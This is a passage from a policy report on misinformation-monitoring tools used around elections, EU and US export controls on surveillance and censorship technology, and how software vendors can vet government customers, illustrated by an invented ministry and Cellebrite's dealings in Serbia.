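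Build Up's report gives totals and sample posts but not the full collection. It names the most active accounts and reproduces individual posts, in one case with a TikTok user's handle. Most of the named accounts belong to parties, broadcasters or well-known commentators, but the report sets out no rule for concealing private users, and anyone could find the original posts from the text of the samples. The report also urges the telecommunications regulator to press platforms harder on harmful content, in consultation with civil society. Parliament later strengthened the regulator without seeking public opinion.

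### Has anyone used them against critics?

There is no public evidence that a government has used iVerify, eMonitor+ or Phoenix to identify, arrest or silence a critic. This is limited reassurance, because nobody appears to have published an audit that looked for such use. An audit would have to establish who had access to the collected posts and the public's tips, and whether the police or government members of a coalition had asked for them. It should pay particular attention to tips, because a WhatsApp message shows the sender's phone number.

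The best evidence comes from Zambia, where European Union observers examined iVerify and the cyber agency during the same campaign and reported no link between them. The EU has some stake in iVerify, since UNDP developed it through an electoral task force it shares with the European Commission. But MISA (2026), a southern African press freedom group, reached a similar judgement. It condemned the agency's part in cases against the president's critics and, in the same statement, asked for more money for iVerify, which it would be unlikely to do if it suspected iVerify of feeding those cases.

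Zambia's police may also not have needed the tool, because they had their own cyber agency and, as in Turkey and Pakistan, the people they pursued were already well known. It would be a harder test of the tool if a government wanted to find thousands of anonymous critics and had no other software.

### Which limits matter

These tools differ from the state ones more in where their results go than in their legal power, since the Turkish and Thai centers cannot prosecute anyone either. Thai officials send links to police officers stationed at their ministry, whereas Panos publishes its verdicts for anyone to read.

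UNDP (2023) recommends that countries using iVerify set up a shared online repository for everyone from disinformation analysts to "government responders". It would list accounts, groups and hashtags already associated with disinformation. The list would help fact-checkers recognise repeat offenders, but police could also use it to identify suspects. It is unclear whether any country has built one.

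Using human fact-checkers is a weaker safeguard than having them work outside the government, because the Thai Center employs people too. Someone at Panos can rate a minister's claim false without contradicting their own boss, while a Thai official has to check the claim with the ministry concerned. Panos still depends on donors and on a government that could make its work difficult.

Publishing methods and verdicts helps outsiders find mistakes. Tsetsura and Adesina could count missing references only because iVerify's fact-checks were public. But the Thai Center also publishes its rulings, and that did not prevent its errors.

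Leaving individuals out of published reports would protect them well, since police cannot identify anyone to arrest from a chart of rising abuse against women candidates. The tools do not do this consistently. Phoenix's report names accounts, and iVerify has to describe a claim closely enough for readers to recognise it. Even when a report contains only totals, the database behind it usually records who wrote each post. Deleting those records after the election would protect people better than leaving their names out of the report.

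### When an election commission or a new government takes over

An outside operator offers little protection if the state can take over the system. Both UNDP tools are open source, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance lists iVerify so that others can reuse it. This helps newsrooms with little money, but a ministry can also install the code and appoint its own fact-checkers.

eMonitor+ has worked with state bodies from the start. UNDP first developed it with Tunisia's broadcasting regulator for the 2019 elections, then adapted it for Lebanon's election supervisory commission, according to *The use of Artificial Intelligence in electoral processes in Lebanon* (2022). Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021 and decreed prison terms for false news the following year. It is unclear whether the regulator still had the tool by then, but an agency that was independent when UNDP assessed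 it could have been under much greater pressure three years later. Zambia's change was less abrupt, but there too the president who signed the cyber laws had come to power promising to free the media.

UNDP could reasonably answer that a determined government has other ways to get monitoring software. Bangladesh's counter-terrorism police, for example, invited bids for it. Refusing to work with election commissions would also leave them with whatever their security services recommended, which may be worse. But UNDP also provides a tested set of categories, trained staff and the credibility of the United Nations, which are harder to buy than software.

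During Nepal's March 2026 election, the election commission monitored social media with help from security agencies instead of using eMonitor+, according to UNDP's *Monitoring Digital Media during Nepal's 2026 Elections* (2026). A small UNDP team used eMonitor+ to write trend reports on subjects such as hate speech, and the commission drew on some of these reports at press meetings to discourage abuse. Riccardo Barranca, a UNDP adviser, said UNDP did not advocate using the tool to punish people who broke the election code.

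He also suggested that the commission consider adopting eMonitor+ permanently before the local elections, likely in 2027. The commission can impose penalties as severe as cancelling a candidacy, according to eKantipur's *How is the Election Commission monitoring social media?* (2026). Santosh Sigdel of Digital Rights Nepal had asked the commission whether its existing "foreign software" could read private messages as well as public posts. If the commission adopted eMonitor+, it would hold the collected posts and also have the power to punish their authors. UNDP advises against combining the two, but the commission would not be bound by that advice.

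## Export controls on surveillance and censorship technology

Pakistan and Bangladesh bought much of their filtering and interception equipment from foreign companies. A supplier's home government can stop such sales through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Most controls cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Controls on telephone interception systems were added in 2012, after the Libyan regime had used such tools on a mass scale. The main international lists do not include tools that only censor, so a company needs a licence to sell censorship equipment only if the equipment also does something the rules cover, or if officials object to the buyer.

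### The EU's definition of a cyber-surveillance item

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) has applied since September 2021. Its Annex I lists products that need an export licence, including several kinds of surveillance equipment, and its Article 5 adds a control on unlisted cyber-surveillance items. The regulation defines these as products "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people through computer and telecommunications systems, whether the product monitors the data there, takes it out or analyses it.

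The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) contains the fullest official explanation of these words. The European Commission issued the guidelines to exporters as a recommendation, and the law firm Hughes Hubbard notes that they do not legally bind exporters.

A product is "specially designed" if the company developed it mainly for covert surveillance, even if it has other uses. Software for billing, marketing or network security is therefore outside the definition, even if a customer could spy with it. Surveillance is "covert" if the people being watched cannot readily notice it, and so cannot avoid it or change their behaviour. Under the guidelines, collecting data from public places can also count as covert if the collector uses the data for a purpose that people do not know about. That could describe a police database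 of public posts, although a company could argue that people who post publicly expect strangers to read their posts.

Adding AI can bring a product within the definition of a cyber-surveillance item. An ordinary street camera does not meet it, but a system that combines cameras with AI could. Similarly, a language model that sorts intercepted messages for a police force could become part of a cyber-surveillance system, although the model alone would not be one.

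### How Article 5 works

An exporter of an unlisted item needs a licence if its national authority tells it that the item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that is aware of such a purpose without having been told by the authority must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. A member state can also pass its own law requiring a licence when an exporter only has grounds to suspect such a purpose. The European Commission (2026) collects these national measures in the EU's Official Journal.

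The word "aware" sets a high threshold. Under the guidelines, the exporter must have positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and a theoretical risk is not enough. But it cannot protect itself by asking no questions, because it must take steps to find out whether misuse is intended.

A European company that wants to sell covert monitoring software to the Turkish police would know that press groups have documented journalists jailed over accurate reports. Arbitrary detention is a form of internal repression, but the company would have positive knowledge only if it learned that the police meant to use this software in such cases, which no police force would state in a tender.

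Under the guidelines, exporters should work out whether the product fits the definition, consider how a foreign user could misuse it, examine the buyer and any distributors, and act on what they find. Warning signs include sales material that advertises covert surveillance, reports that someone has misused a similar product, and a buyer with an obvious relationship to a government that has a record of repression. Every ministry in a repressive state has such a relationship, so this last sign does little to distinguish a health ministry from a police intelligence unit. Companies can voluntarily run similar checks on products that the regulation does not cover.

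### The Wassenaar test for internet surveillance systems

Many of the EU's listed items come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common control lists and then write them into their own laws. In December 2013 the members agreed to control systems that monitor communications on internet networks, which now appear in the EU list as entry 5A001.j. Turkey, India and Russia are members, but China is not. Any change to the lists needs every member's consent.

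A system needs a licence under this entry only if it meets every element in the table. The right-hand column shows how these elements apply to a social listening product of the kind marketing firms use.

| Element | Does a social listening product meet it? |
|---|---|
| Works on a carrier-class network, such as a national internet backbone | No. It takes posts from platforms' data interfaces and web pages |
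| Analyses traffic there at the application layer, the level of web pages and messages | No. It analyses posts after publication |
| Extracts selected metadata and content from that traffic | No, although it extracts the same kind of data from posts |
| Indexes the extracted data | No, although it indexes posts |
| Is specially designed to search by "hard selectors", such as a person's name, email address or phone number | Sometimes. Many products can search for a named account |
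| Is specially designed to map the relationships of a person or group | Sometimes. Account mapping does this |

The product does not meet the entry's criteria because of where it gets its data. The entry also excludes systems specially designed for marketing, and the guidelines add that it does not apply to social networks or commercial search engines, which process data that users provide. Yet a ministry could use the product to look up an activist and chart everyone who reposts her, which is close to what the entry's last two elements describe.

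The digital rights group Access Now reviewed this control and a related one on intrusion software, which breaks into phones and computers. It found both narrowly tailored to technologies whose only purpose is surveillance. That narrowness was an advantage in 2013, when analysing a whole population's public posts still took a lot of staff, but language models have since made such analysis cheap.

Another EU entry covers software that police use to analyse intercepted communications. It would not cover a social listening product either, because such a product works without interception.

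### American controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls internet surveillance systems that meet the Wassenaar test. Under separate crime-control rules, it requires licences for police equipment such as fingerprint analysers, and officials consider the risk of human rights abuses before granting them.

In July 2024, BIS (2024) proposed broader rules that would have controlled exports to foreign security agencies, restricted the support that Americans give them and added two kinds of facial recognition technology to the control list. The controls would then have depended on the buyer's role as well as the product's design. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), which covers the eighteen months to June 2026, mentions no final version. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026)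 lists a proposal to revise the crime-control items among the rulemakings that Commerce has withdrawn, but it is unclear whether this is the facial recognition proposal.

The Entity List is more flexible because it names particular foreign organisations. A listing usually covers everything under US export jurisdiction, including products that need no licence for other buyers. BIS used it against Sandvine, the Canadian supplier of Pakistan's first web filter. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS added 143 entities in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. BIS also issued an Affiliates Rule, which extended the controls to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended the rule within two months, during trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

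Recent American rules on AI deal mostly with chips and China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The aim is to stop these companies from renting chips they cannot buy. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier meets reporting requirements. BIS added Thailand because of the risk that chips would be diverted, not because of how the Thai government treats its critics.

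The same rule removed the controls on AI model weights, the parameters that make a model work, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Those controls were part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

The US government is promoting exports of AI, which its official documents now call "super intelligence", or SI. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications from groups of companies offering complete packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported that Commerce chose 33 of these groups in November. American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments, and the chosen groups get faster export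 control reviews and referrals for federal financing. Faster reviews could leave officials less time to examine how a foreign ministry treats its critics, although most AI software needs no licence.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU control list and Article 5 | In force |
| EU guidelines on Article 5 | Published in October 2024, not binding |
| US Entity List | In force |
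| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US controls on foreign security agencies and facial recognition | Proposed in July 2024, no final rule found |
| US controls on AI model weights | Removed on 19 November 2026, never enforced |
| US licences for chips that serve embargoed countries remotely | In force since 19 November 2026, open for comment until January |
| US licences for advanced chips to Thailand and four other countries | In force since 19 November 2026, open for comment until January |

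### Three products under the rules

The first product is a filtering appliance that a telephone company installs to block websites. It analyses traffic on a carrier's network, so it meets two elements of the Wassenaar test that a social listening product fails. But a box that only reads a site's name and breaks the connection still fails the test, because it does not index what it reads, search for people or map their relationships. Article 5 probably does not cover it either. The regulation's preamble mentions deep packet inspection only in connection with covert surveillance. The main purpose of this box is blocking, and blocking a newspaper is not surveillance, however badly a government uses the box.

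The result could change if the appliance kept records of its users. Geedge's system in Pakistan can reportedly show which phone and SIM card visited a site, so it has some of the search capability the test requires. If it also indexed traffic and mapped people's relationships, a European company selling the same system would need a licence. Geedge is Chinese, so the EU's rules do not apply to it.

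Some filters need a licence because of their encryption rather than their filtering. The guidelines point out that many network products contain encryption functions that are on the control list. Officials can still refuse an encryption licence on human rights grounds, because the regulation requires them to take human rights into account.

A social listening subscription is not on the EU list, and Article 5 exempts it if the vendor designed it for marketing. The vendor would have a weaker case for exemption if it built a version for the police to follow chosen accounts and map their followers, as Thai police procurement papers described. The two versions might share nearly all their code, but the main purpose of the police version would be covert surveillance, and the vendor's own brochure could prove it.

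Customers who subscribe to software use it on the vendor's servers and never receive a copy of the program. BIS has generally taken the view that this kind of access is not in itself an export, so even a product on a control list could fall outside export controls when sold this way.

Export controls are weakest for access to general language models. No entry on the EU list describes these models, because they are designed for many purposes rather than specially for covert surveillance. The United States has removed its entry for model weights, which customers who only have access to a model do not receive. The November rule on remote computing does not cover Turkey, Thailand, Bangladesh, Pakistan or India, because they are not under a US arms embargo. It also applies only when a data centre supplies computing power equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than censorship needs.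 A policy-following classifier like CoPE runs on a single graphics card.

| Product | EU control list | EU Article 5 | US controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that only blocks | Not caught, apart from any encryption functions | Probably not caught | Caught if the buyer is on the Entity List, or for encryption |
| Filter that also indexes traffic, searches by person and maps relationships | Caught | Not needed, because the item is listed | Caught |
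| Social listening for marketing | Not caught | Not caught | Probably not caught if the vendor supplies only access |
| Social listening built for covert police use | Not caught | Caught if the authority or the exporter knows of the purpose | Probably not caught if the vendor supplies only access |
| Access to a general language model | Not caught | Not caught | Probably not caught |

The rules therefore apply more fully to equipment that reads private traffic than to software that helps officials decide which public posts to suppress. This is defensible, since intercepting private messages is more intrusive than reading public ones. But in the documented cases in Turkey and India, people were detained or lost posts or accounts over things they had published openly.

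### What the licensing figures reveal

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024. Member states granted 293 licences and refused 13, so they refused about 4 percent of the applications they decided. In 2023 they granted 330 and refused 20, or nearly 6 percent.

A low refusal rate can mean that officials approve almost everything, that companies do not apply when they expect a refusal, or that most buyers are police forces in countries with working courts. The totals cannot show which of these applies because they do not match each licence to a buyer.

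According to Il Sole 24 Ore, 233 of the 320 applications concerned telecommunications interception, 46 communications monitoring software and 18 intrusion software. Even if the remaining 23 all concerned internet surveillance systems or unlisted items under Article 5, those two categories together would account for only about 7% of applications. Thousands of companies sell software that collects public posts, so nearly all of that trade must take place without a licence.

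*Looking the Other Way* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) argues that member states have kept exporting surveillance technology to governments that probably used it for abuses. It describes exports from countries including Bulgaria and Poland to destinations such as Azerbaijan and Rwanda. According to Quartz (2026), only about half of the 27 member states answered the group's requests for export data. Human Rights Watch (2026) later acknowledged in a statement on Bulgaria that a licence does not prove that an export took place. But the licences do show that officials were willing to allow the sales, and the regulation is supposed to improve those decisions.

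The Commission told The Record that member states are ultimately responsible for deciding what to export. That is legally correct, but it weakens the controls because a company can benefit from being based in a country whose officials ask few questions. Human Rights Watch also says the Commission's January 2024 reporting guidelines severely limit the value of the transparency rules, while the Commission says they allow more detailed statistics. Both can be true, since a more detailed count by product still does not tell the public which police force received the equipment. The Commission planned to consult exporters on changes in July, including to the cyber-surveillance controls, according to Yang (2026), in *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review*.

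### Objections and replies

A government largely does not need an exporter for classifiers if it can download an open-weight model, and the main control lists exempt software in the public domain anyway. Controls can still apply to related services, such as a contractor connecting the model to a feed of intercepted messages, but they can do little about a ministry whose own programmers connect it to public posts.

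Cloud access is a weaker objection, because the November rule shows that regulators can control remote use. BIS did this indirectly, by making the licence for the chips depend on whom the data centre serves. A similar rule could make an AI provider responsible for selling access to a foreign censorship office. But the rule would have to identify the customer and the use, because the computing power involved would be too small to notice.

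Middlemen can hide the buyer. Bangladesh bought Israeli equipment through companies in Singapore and two EU countries, Cyprus and Hungary. The EU guidelines tell exporters to examine distributors and resellers, and American enforcement gives companies a financial reason to do so. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier. It had sold to a customer that was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List, and BIS said the company had "reason to know". This approach works when the real buyer is on a list, but an unlisted censorship office can buy under its own name.

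When one supplier leaves, another can replace it, as Geedge replaced Sandvine in Pakistan. Blocking a sale can still delay the buyer and raise its costs. A supplier's government may also have reasons to block a sale that a competitor would make anyway, for the same reason that a pharmacist should not sell poison to a would-be murderer who could buy it across the street.

Security researchers have the strongest complaint about overly broad controls. When BIS (2015) proposed adopting the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software and internet surveillance, they feared they would need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw. BIS adopted the controls only in 2021, with exceptions for much defensive work. Under the EU guidelines, the controls are not meant to affect researchers who share information to fix vulnerabilities.

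A licence requirement for all software that collects public posts would cover Build Up's study of incitement in Bangladesh, fact-checkers at iVerify and any university that studies troll farms, while a ministry with a few programmers could avoid it by building its own collector. A rule based on the buyer, like the American proposal of 2024, would spare most of these users because they are not security agencies. But officials would still have to decide which agencies count as security agencies. Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center, for example, belongs to a digital ministry and has no power of arrest, yet it sends links to police officers who work in the same building.

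## How a vendor can check a government customer

Most software that collects and classifies public posts needs no export licence, so the company that makes it usually decides alone whether to sell it to a foreign ministry. Human rights due diligence means finding out how a company's products could harm people's rights, trying to prevent the harm, and answering for it afterwards. The standard comes from the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding, though later guidance and legislation draw on them.

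### The UN Guiding Principles

Under the standards archived in "The World and Japan" Database (2011), every company, whatever its size, should respect human rights, even where the local government does not. It should assess the actual and possible harm, act on what it finds, check whether its response worked, and tell outsiders what it did. It should consult the people it may affect or, if it cannot reach them, independent experts and human rights defenders. It should repeat the assessment before a new sale or a major decision, and when social tensions rise.

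What the company owes depends on how it is involved in the harm. The examples in the table are invented.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its own staff publish a critic's home address | Stop, and help to repair the harm |
| It contributes | It builds a feature that sends critics' names to the police, who jail them | Stop contributing, press the customer to change, and help to repair the harm |
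| Its product is directly linked | A ministry breaks its contract and uses a marketing tool to find a critic | Press the customer to change, and consider leaving if that fails |

The Guiding Principles define leverage as the ability to change a customer's behaviour. When a vendor's product is linked to an abuse but the vendor did not contribute to it, the vendor should weigh its leverage, how much it depends on the customer, how severe the abuse is, and whether leaving would harm people's rights. The line between contributing and being linked is blurry, and a vendor has an interest in claiming that it was only linked to an abuse, because it then has no duty to repair the harm.

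Due diligence does not guarantee protection from lawsuits. Most countries prohibit complicity in a crime, and the usual test in international criminal law is whether someone knowingly gave practical help that had a substantial effect on the crime. If a vendor documents the risks and then makes the sale, its records could help prove that it knew.

### The State Department's guidance

On 30 September 2020 the US State Department published voluntary guidance that applies the UN Guiding Principles to surveillance products. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020) quotes its central advice that companies should consider whether to go ahead with a deal if they identify a risk that the user will probably misuse the product to violate human rights.

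*U.S. State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes guidance for products that a foreign government can use to monitor people or collect their communications, even if the maker never intended that use. The guidance can therefore apply to a social listening subscription designed for marketing, which the export control lists leave out. The table shows what a company should review before it agrees to a sale.

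| Review | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| The product | Reports that someone has misused a similar product |
| The agency that will use it | Detention of journalists, or close ties to security services that have misused such tools |
| The country's laws | Vague powers over speech or data, and no independent courts to check them |
| Resellers, contractors and other users | The stated user is probably not the only one |

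A warning sign does not end a deal by itself. The company should weigh it with the others and the circumstances. This is sensible because almost every police force has some record of misuse, but it also lets a company record several warning signs and still make the sale.

If the company goes ahead with the sale, it should remove features that invite abuse and address the specific risks in the contract. The contract should limit what the customer may do with the product and who may analyse, store and share the data, and let the company cut off access, updates and training if it alone concludes that the customer is misusing the product. The State Department prefers cloud access to installation on the customer's machines, and expiring licence keys to permanent ones. After the sale, the company should follow political changes in the country, review the customer before each renewal and run a secure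 channel for complaints. If it receives a credible and serious complaint, it should disable the product or limit support until it has investigated. It should publish a report on these measures at least once a year.

Cloud access puts a government's data on a foreign company's servers, which gives an honest customer a reason to object. A dishonest customer can raise the same objection, so a vendor can infer little about a ministry's intentions from its insistence on using its own servers. If the product does run on those servers, though, the vendor can't switch it off.

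The State Department had circulated a first version as the *Draft U.S. Government Guidance for the Export of Hardware, Software and Technology* (2019). ITIF (2019), a Washington technology think tank, objected that "surveillance" describes how a customer uses a product more than the product itself, and that many companies cannot properly judge whether a foreign agency is likely to abuse it. The second objection is reasonable, because a firm with ten employees is unlikely to have an expert on Bangladeshi telecommunications law. But the final guidance suggests asking embassies and local rights groups, which takes few resources, and the Guiding Principles let small companies use simpler procedures unless the possible harm is severe.

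### What EU law requires

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns part of this standard into law. It entered into force in July 2024, and amendments in February 2026 narrowed it. According to the European Commission, member states must write it into national law by July 2028 and apply it to companies from 26 July 2029. Companies that break the rules could then face compensation claims and fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

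As amended, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU. Most specialist vendors of monitoring software are far too small to be covered.

The directive would also require large vendors to check little about their customers. A company must look for harm in its own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". After a sale, that chain includes only partners who distribute, transport or store the product on the company's behalf, not what the buyer does with it. The directive also excludes the distribution of export-controlled products once officials have authorised the export. A vendor that runs the software on its own servers might still be covered, since it could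 be hard to argue that screening a ministry's critics there falls outside its own operations. No court has had a reason to decide this yet.

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC call for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* argued that technology companies should have to consider harmful uses before they deal with high-risk clients. The argument is stronger for software than for most goods, because a software company often issues the passwords and so can know who uses its product. The main binding duty on a European vendor is still the notification duty in the export rules.

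### An invented ministry, seven months before an election

A European company with 60 employees sells software that collects and classifies public posts. The communications ministry of a hybrid regime offers it €900,000 for a system that finds false claims about the government. The ministry has a genuine reason to want one, because a false rumour at the last election that polling stations had closed early kept some voters at home. The next election is seven months away, and the minister is a candidate. The company investigates and finds the following.

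| Question | Finding | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What can the ministry legally do? | It can publish rebuttals and ask platforms to remove posts. A separate law punishes false information that harms the state with up to three years in prison | Serious: a flag could lead to a prison sentence |
| Who supplies the labels? | Ministry staff, working from the ministry's own statements | Serious: accurate criticism can count as false |
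| Does the customer learn who wrote a post? | Yes. It wants the author of each flagged post and the accounts that share it most | Serious: phone companies register customers under their real names |
| Do the police get the results? | A liaison officer from the interior ministry receives a weekly list | Serious |
| Can an author appeal? | Only in court after a charge, and trials take about nine months to begin | Too slow to help before the election |
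| Who keeps the audit logs? | The ministry | Weak: it could withhold them |
| Can the company switch the system off? | Yes, within an hour, because it runs the servers | Good |

The company estimates how many people this could affect. A system that flags 300 posts a day for 210 days produces 63,000 flags. If each post has a different author and the ministry refers 1 percent of them to the police, that is 630 people. In the earlier example of a classifier that copied a ministry's labels, 60 of the 260 flagged posts were accurate. At that rate, about 145 of the 630 people would have written something true. The police might charge only a few of them, but a visit from an officer a month before the vote could silence the others.

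The power to switch the system off helps only if the company learns that something is wrong. A person arrested over a post will not know that software flagged it, and the ministry holds the logs that would show this. The contract could require the ministry to hand over the logs each week, but they would record only what the software flagged, not what the police did next.

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* advises technology companies to work with local civil society to determine whether a government body operates without political interference. Here the company calls a lawyers' association and two newspapers, which report that police questioned four journalists last year over articles the ministry had denied. The minister is also a candidate, which alone would have been reason to doubt the ministry's independence.

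The company refuses to provide the system as requested. It would be building the list of authors and would know where the list was going, so it would probably be contributing to any wrongful arrest, not just linked to it.

The company then offers instead to send the ministry a daily list of the claims that are spreading, worded by the software, with the number of posts making each claim. The ministry would receive no posts, links or account names, and the company would delete the authors' names when it collected the posts, so that nobody could later force it to hand them over. If the ministry accepts, the company should reverse its decision and sell.

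In this version, the ministry still decides which claims are false, and the harsh law still exists. But a wrong label now leads to a wrong rebuttal, which the ministry could publish anyway and which newspapers can answer. An official could still search for people who made a listed claim, but the software would save very little work. Changing any one of the other serious facts would not be enough. If independent fact-checkers supplied the labels, for example, the police would still receive the names of people who had repeated a false story in good faith. If the contract dropped only the police list, the ministry would still have the names and could email them to the police.

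The ministry's response to the offer is also evidence of its intentions. A ministry that only wants to rebut rumours loses little without the names. It might reasonably want to see some posts to tell a joke from a lie, but the company's own staff could check samples for that. If it abandons the whole project because it cannot have the names, it probably wanted them so that it could act against the people named.

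A vendor can also reverse its decision to sell. If the ministry asks for account names "temporarily", for security reasons, three weeks before the election, the contract should let the vendor refuse and leave at once. The vendor should also schedule a review before the election, because the first annual renewal falls five months after it.

If refused, the ministry could still build its own system from an open-weight classifier, but with seven months left, a delay might matter more than in an ordinary year. The company also has more leverage before it signs than after.

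### Cellebrite in Serbia

The Israeli company Cellebrite makes UFED, a tool police use to extract data from locked phones. UFED does not deal with misinformation, but Cellebrite had to decide what to do about a government customer that used it against journalists.

In February 2024 Serbian police stopped the investigative journalist Slaviša Milanov, supposedly to test him for drunk driving, and plain-clothes officers questioned him about his work. He had left his phone switched off at the station's reception, and nobody asked for the passcode. Afterwards he noticed signs of tampering and took the phone to Amnesty International's Security Lab. Amnesty's *Serbia* reported that the authorities had unlocked it with UFED and then installed NoviSpy, spyware that can capture data and turn on the microphone or camera. Amnesty attributed NoviSpy to Serbia's Security Information Agency.

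Early in its research, Amnesty asked Cellebrite about its products, and the company replied that it licensed them strictly for lawful use, with a warrant or consent. On 16 December 2024 it promised to investigate (Cellebrite, 2024). Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Serbia* includes Amnesty's account of a new case involving a youth activist after the report came out, and of evidence of at least two others. On 25 February 2025, 71 days after promising to investigate and about a year after the police unlocked Milanov's phone, Cellebrite announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products.

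Cellebrite already had much of what the State Department recommends, including an ethics committee, licence terms that required lawful use, and a yearly review of the countries it sold to. Yet the victim, not the company, noticed the problem, and a rights group proved it. Cellebrite may also have had less chance than usual to check this customer. SHARE Foundation's *Abuses fail to dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia* notes that the Serbian police received the device as a donation from Norway's foreign ministry, through a UN agency. A donor may feel less need than a seller to vet a police force, because people don't expect a gift to be a surveillance deal.

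The halt had limited effects. Cellebrite did not name the customers it had cut off, and Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) called for an end to all exports of such technology to Serbia until independent oversight existed. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, later reported a deal with MRG Import-Export, a Belgrade company that also supplies Cellebrite's tools to police in Bosnia and Herzegovina and in Montenegro. Surveillance of the opposition also continued. *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least 14 Serbians had been targeted with advanced spyware since December 2025, around the time of local elections. One was a member of parliament, and a television network friendly to the ruling party read another victim's text messages live. At least one infection used Pegasus, which can infect a phone without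 physical access, so the attackers did not need Cellebrite's tools.

An earlier decision by Cellebrite shows why the State Department prefers licences that expire. The company cancelled its contracts in Russia and Belarus in March 2021, which ended updates for the devices there. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Evidence of Russia hacking activists device highlights alleged failure by Cellebrite* describes reports that the authorities were still using the tools on political detainees' phones more than a year later. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* identifies one such phone, which belonged to Pivovarov, an activist who spent about three years in custody. He first contacted Citizen Lab in autumn 2025, more than four years after the cancellation.

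Cellebrite has also ended contracts in Bangladesh, Hong Kong and China, but apparently not in Kenya or Jordan, where Citizen Lab found similar abuses. Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril* suggests that Jordanian authorities have used Cellebrite's products since at least 2020. Citizen Lab sent Cellebrite its findings in December 2025 and received two replies through Cellebrite's public relations company. If a vendor acts only when outsiders produce forensic proof, the burden of checking its customers falls on the victims.

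### Regime type as a screen

Cellebrite says that it reviews indexes of democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and that it has stopped selling in more than 60 countries since 2020. This kind of screen is cheap, a salesperson cannot talk a company out of it, and the indexes contain a lot of information about courts and the press that a small firm could not collect itself.

A country's index rating is much weaker for deciding on a particular customer. The indices disagree about countries such as Thailand and India, and governments can change faster than contracts, as Zambia's did after its president promised to free the media. A country label also does not distinguish a health ministry that tracks vaccine rumours from an intelligence service. The State Department advises looking at the specific agency where appropriate.

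Democracies monitor their critics too. Statewatch's *From elite IDF units to European police* (2026) reported in December that police across Europe were using Cellebrite's software on activists, journalists and migrants, often without properly applying legal safeguards. Reports about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) appeared the same week, based on documents that the Christian Science Monitor and University of California, Berkeley researchers had examined. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that ICE planned to watch "all social media activities" in real time, on platforms from Facebook to Pinterest, and had sought contractors to supply daily summaries of "negative references to ICE".

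ICE says it aims to identify threats that could disrupt its lawful work. Monitoring threats against officers is legitimate, but most negative references to an agency are not threats. The documents show what ICE wanted to buy, and Wilkins does not describe anyone ICE detained because of a summary. A vendor that asked ICE the questions from the invented example would still find that the agency can detain people and wants a list of criticism of itself.

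This monitoring is not confined to one party's opponents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) describes how the US Postal Service used AI tools in 2021 to follow right-leaning accounts that were discussing protests against lockdowns. In 2025 the State Department announced that it would use AI to examine the social media of student visa holders. The department's 2020 guidance warns companies about customers who target people for their political opinions, but it covers only foreign customers. The group wants Congress to bar federally funded law enforcement agencies from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations online. Such a rule would bind the agencies directly, so it would not depend on vendors refusing to sell to them.

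Regime type still helps a company decide how thoroughly to check. The company could reasonably examine any customer that wants account names, and examine it more closely where judges cannot safely rule against the government. It shouldn't skip the check just because a country scores well on democracy.

### The critics who call all of it censorship

Some American critics think that even democratic governments should not try to counter misinformation. *The Coordinated Foreign Assault on American Speech And Elections*, from the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, describes online speech laws in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and elsewhere as a global censorship regime that also suppresses Americans' speech. The group counts disinformation researchers as part of that regime. It objects to the EU's observatories, which monitor online speech at scale, and to past American public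 funding for the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation. On this view, a vendor should refuse the Danish government as readily as the Turkish one, and UNDP's iVerify would be suspect too.

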